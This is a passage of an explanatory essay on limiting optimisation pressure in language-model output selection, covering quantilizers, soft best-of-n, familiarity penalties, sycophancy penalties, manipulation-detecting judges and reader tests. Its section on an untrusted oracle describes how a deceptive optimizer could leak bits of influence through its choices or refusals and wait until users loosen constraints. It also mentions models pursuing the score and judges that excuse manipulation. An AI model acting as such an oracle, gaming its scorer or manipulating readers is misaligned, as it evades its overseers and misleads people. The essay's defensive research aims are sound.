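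Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached the same rule while looking for a version of best-of-n sampling that does not get worse as n grows. Suppose a reward model disagrees with people's real preferences on 1% of pairs of ordinary drafts. If the charity picks at random from the top twentieth, these errors can distort the chosen draft's measured success against ordinary drafts by at most 20 percentage points, whether it generates 100 drafts or 100,000. With ordinary best-of-n sampling, the limit grows with n, and at 100 drafts it is already too high to guarantee anything. The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-n sampling, since both methods need tuning.

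*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. The essay also raises the questions of how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. A random pick is also safe only if few of the apples are rotten. If a third of the drafts from the charity's model hint at blame, no value of q will make such hints rare.

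Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If a chatbot quantilizes each of seven replies at q = 0.05, the limit rises from 20 times for one reply to 20⁷ times, or about 1.3 billion, for the whole conversation.

Milder selection reduces good qualities as well as bad ones. If quality and influence both rise in proportion to the score, switching from the best of 100 drafts to a random one from the top 5% reduces the gain in each by about a fifth. Milder selection is therefore attractive only if manipulative texts are concentrated at the very top of the ranking and good texts are not.

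### An optimizer that nobody trusts

The quantilizer's bound is relative to the generator's ordinary output, so it offers little protection if the generator pursues a goal of its own. The tests on o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can push models towards pursuing the score. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer considers the worst case, an "oracle" that reliably finds outputs that satisfy a request but may choose among them for some hidden purpose.

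Fischer proposes adding an arbitrary requirement. The user picks a random function that assigns every possible output a whole number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only outputs whose number is 0. This keeps about one in m of the otherwise acceptable outputs, regardless of their content.

Suppose 10³⁰ possible answers would satisfy the request, 10¹⁰ of them are dangerous, and m is 10²⁸. About 100 acceptable answers survive. The chance that at least one dangerous answer survives is at most 1 in 10¹⁸, and the chance that no acceptable answer survives is below 1%. The oracle can still choose among the 100 survivors, which is 6.6 bits of influence over the result. A larger m would reduce that influence but raise the chance that no acceptable answer survives.

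A commenter pointed out that the oracle can also refuse to answer, which gives it one more bit per question, or a kilobyte after about 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed and thought the problem could be worse, because a user who gets no answer may try again with a smaller m. A deceptive oracle could therefore stay silent until the user had loosened the requirement enough to let a dangerous answer through.

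The writer Gwern objected that even one bit can matter when many ordinary answers are unsafe. In Gwern's example, a plan to cure cancer needs a database, and one of the two obvious choices comes with default passwords that let outsiders steal the oracle. Another commenter replied that under Fischer's method, the oracle could use one bit only to choose between two complete plans that had survived at random, so it could not pick which detail to change.

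That reply works for the oracle's choices, but it doesn't answer another of Gwern's points. A random acceptable plan is only as safe as acceptable plans usually are, and most of them might omit the same precaution. The council's leaflet about a new road has this problem if most acceptable leaflets don't mention the noise. Fischer's method assumes that dangerous answers are a tiny share of acceptable ones, which is plausible for plans to take over the world but not for guilt trips. If one in 100 acceptable appeals hints at blame, random selection brings the charity's chance of sending such an appeal back down to 1%, but no lower.

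### Hedging against a wrong score

Quantilizing treats all the top drafts alike. Soft best-of-n sampling instead gives every draft a chance that rises with its score:

P(return draft i) = exp(λ × rᵢ) / (exp(λ × r₁) + … + exp(λ × rₙ))

Here rᵢ is the score of draft i, and λ, the inverse of the "temperature", sets how strongly the score affects the choice. If three drafts score 0, 1 and 2, their chances of being chosen at λ = 1 are 9%, 24% and 67%. At λ = 3 the best draft's chance is 95%, and at λ = 0 all three are equally likely.

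Khalaf and colleagues devised a way to choose λ from a sample of outputs that have both a score and a trusted measure of quality. They look for the λ at which score and quality are no longer correlated among the texts the procedure returns. Stronger selection improves quality up to that value and reduces it beyond that.

One test used 60,000 responses by a small language model to one prompt, with the scorer deliberately corrupted so that among the top-scoring responses a higher score meant lower quality. When the corruption affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n sampling, starting at around n = 50. In a more realistic test, small reward models learned from the preferences of a larger one, with errors in a quarter of the labels. Quality peaked and then declined with best-of-n sampling, but tuned soft selection kept it at the peak. When a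 reward model was wrong throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the score.

The tuning can fail if influence also raises the trusted measure. If the charity tuned λ on how much supporters liked each appeal, and flattery made them like it more, flattery would count as quality. The charity would need a measure that flattery can't raise, such as whether supporters correctly understood what the repairs cost. The tuning also assumes that quality has a single peak, which is not always true.

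Another kind of hedging lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal response to ordinary texts. The network does this badly on unusual texts, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a text is. The search subtracts a multiple of that error from the text's score. The extra computation is of the same order as the scoring itself.

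This recovered much of the accuracy that strong selection had destroyed. The figures are the percentage of correct answers when selecting from 512 responses:

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Difficult reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. In one example, the reward model alone ranked a wrong answer to a school problem first out of 1,000. The answer was long and detailed but ignored the required format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th.

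Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested it only on questions with known answers. It may not reduce influence on readers. Guilt trips are extremely familiar because fundraising letters are full of them, so the penalty would hardly affect the charity's hint of blame. It would mostly remove strange texts that exploit quirks of the reward model, so the selected texts might influence people more than before, as the images made with robustified vision networks did.

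### The smallest sufficient penalty

If someone can name the property they are worried about, they can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues worked out how many points are needed to stop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from making a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of a reply with score r by an amount proportional to exp(β × r), where β is the strength of the training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × r) among replies that agree with the user's false belief, and m₀ the average among replies that correct it. The penalty for agreeing is

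λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. The trained model then agrees exactly as often as it did before training. Of all the models that agree no more often than that, it is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would have produced.

Suppose β is 1 and 30% of a model's replies agree with a false belief. Half the agreeing replies score 2 and half score 0, while every correction scores 1. Agreeing replies and corrections both average 1, but training would still raise the share of agreeing replies to 40%, because those that score 2 gain more share than those that score 0 lose. Subtracting 0.43 points from the score of every agreeing reply would keep the share at 30%.

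The theorem does not cover best-of-n sampling, but Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the score reduced sycophancy there too. Best-of-n sampling also allows a simpler correction, in which the software picks one of the n drafts at random, notes whether it has the property, and returns the highest-scoring draft that matches it in that respect. Hints of blame would then be exactly as common among the charity's winners as among its ordinary drafts.

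These corrections prevent an increase in agreement but don't reduce the generator's existing tendency to agree. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They have not tested whether their correction preserves the benefits of training better than cruder penalties do.

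All of this requires a detector that can tell which texts have the property, and that keeps working when the search selects texts it doesn't flag. A reply can agree implicitly, or only through the facts it includes, so any practical detector will miss some cases. As with the filter for unsafe robot movements, a larger search will find more of the cases the detector misses.

### How good detectors are

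In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how well language models detect ten kinds of hidden influence, including emotional manipulation, false authority and covert advertising. They had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with instructions that produced obvious manipulation in half the replies. Other models then judged each reply. When told which kind of manipulation to look for, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed 12% of manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

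Most judges did worse when they had to look for manipulation of any kind. The last column of this table applies their error rates to the example in which manipulative drafts make up the top 1% of scores. It shows how often a manipulative draft wins when the search picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts that passed the judge, assuming that the judge's mistakes don't depend on the score. Without a judge, a manipulative draft wins 63% of the time.

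| Judge | Manipulative replies missed | Clean replies flagged | Manipulative winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 26% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 6% |

Srivastav and colleagues are mainly concerned with auditors, who look for rare cases in a large number of replies. If one reply in 100 is manipulative, only about 4% of the replies that GPT-4.1 flags are manipulative, so auditors would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Claude Opus 4 is the worst judge in the table by that standard, but it is the best for a search, because a false alarm only means generating another draft. The charity would need to generate about 300 drafts to get 100 that pass.

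Even so, with 1,000 passing drafts the share of winners that are manipulative would rise back to 45%. A judge that flags two thirds of clean replies may also reject appeals that are honest and moving, leaving the charity with dull ones.

Real searches would be harder for the judges than this test, where the manipulation was overt, each reply stood alone, and nobody had selected the replies for getting past a judge. Newer models may do better, but greater capability did not reliably help here. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Another judge, QwQ-32B, often produced written reasoning that excused manipulative replies as harmless.

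### Scoring without people

Some tasks can be scored without human preferences. A program can check that every figure in the charity's appeal matches the accounts and that the text is under 200 words, then choose at random among the drafts that pass, so no one's weakness for flattery affects the result. If half the drafts pass, this selection can make any kind of text at most twice as likely.

An automatic check, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, can still favour influential texts as a side effect. According to Shapira and colleagues, though, a check that rewards something undesirable has been specified wrongly and can be corrected, whereas a reward model that does so may be reproducing its raters' preferences accurately, in which case the software has no mistake to fix.

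These checks cover very little. A dull appeal would pass them as easily as a good one. One commenter on Fischer's essay thought that asking an untrusted optimizer for a formally verified proof was getting close to safe, but that proofs alone would not do much to change the world. Replacing human raters with a language model and written rules widens the range of tasks, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods. But language models have learned from human writing, and the model judges in the debate experiments rewarded false claims of authority.

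### Testing winners on new readers

None of these methods measures what a selected text does to the people who read it. A test before release could do so by comparing selected with unselected texts:

1. Choose a few hundred questions with known answers, including some that people often get wrong. Fix the generator, the instructions and the scorer.
2. Generate 1,000 drafts for each question. Keep one at random (n = 1), the best of the first 16, the best of the first 100 and the best of all 1,000. To test a remedy as well, add a random draft from the top 5%.
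3. Recruit readers who resemble the eventual audience and took no part in the scoring. Assign each at random to one type of draft, or to a group that reads nothing, without telling them which drafts the search selected.
4. Ask for their answers and their confidence before reading, straight afterwards and a month later.
5. Compare the groups on how far beliefs moved and on how many answers were correct.

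If stronger selection produces texts that change readers' beliefs more, a rise in the accuracy of those beliefs suggests that the texts explain things better, and a fall suggests that they mislead. If readers like the selected texts more but their beliefs don't change, the scorer mostly rewards a pleasant style.

A charity appeal has no right answer, but the charity can ask supporters factual questions about the school and the repairs. It can also tell them afterwards how it chose the appeal and ask whether they still endorse their decision to give. This last question comes close to testing for manipulation as Tarsney defines it, which depends on what people would choose under better conditions.

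The test needs many readers. Suppose drafts differ in how far they move beliefs, with a standard deviation a tenth of that between individual readers, and the correlation between score and influence is 0.4. The best of 16 drafts would then move beliefs further than a random draft by only 0.07 of the standard deviation between readers. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 3,100 readers in each group. For the best of 1,000, the difference is 0.13 and about 930 readers are enough. Including a much larger n than the charity plans to use can therefore show, with fewer readers, whether selection increases or decreases influence, although the effect at n = 16 may not follow the same trend.

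At this price, nobody can test every email. The charity would instead test a combination of generator, scorer and n, and repeat the test when one of them changed. It would also have to avoid revising the system until it passed, because the test readers' responses would then help select the system, making the readers part of the scorer. If a misleading system has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten slightly different versions will pass, even with new readers each time.

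A reader test will also usually miss rare harmful outputs. If one winner in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a test of 500 winners has a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. Limiting the strength of selection, as a quantilizer does, offers more protection against such rare outputs than testing does.
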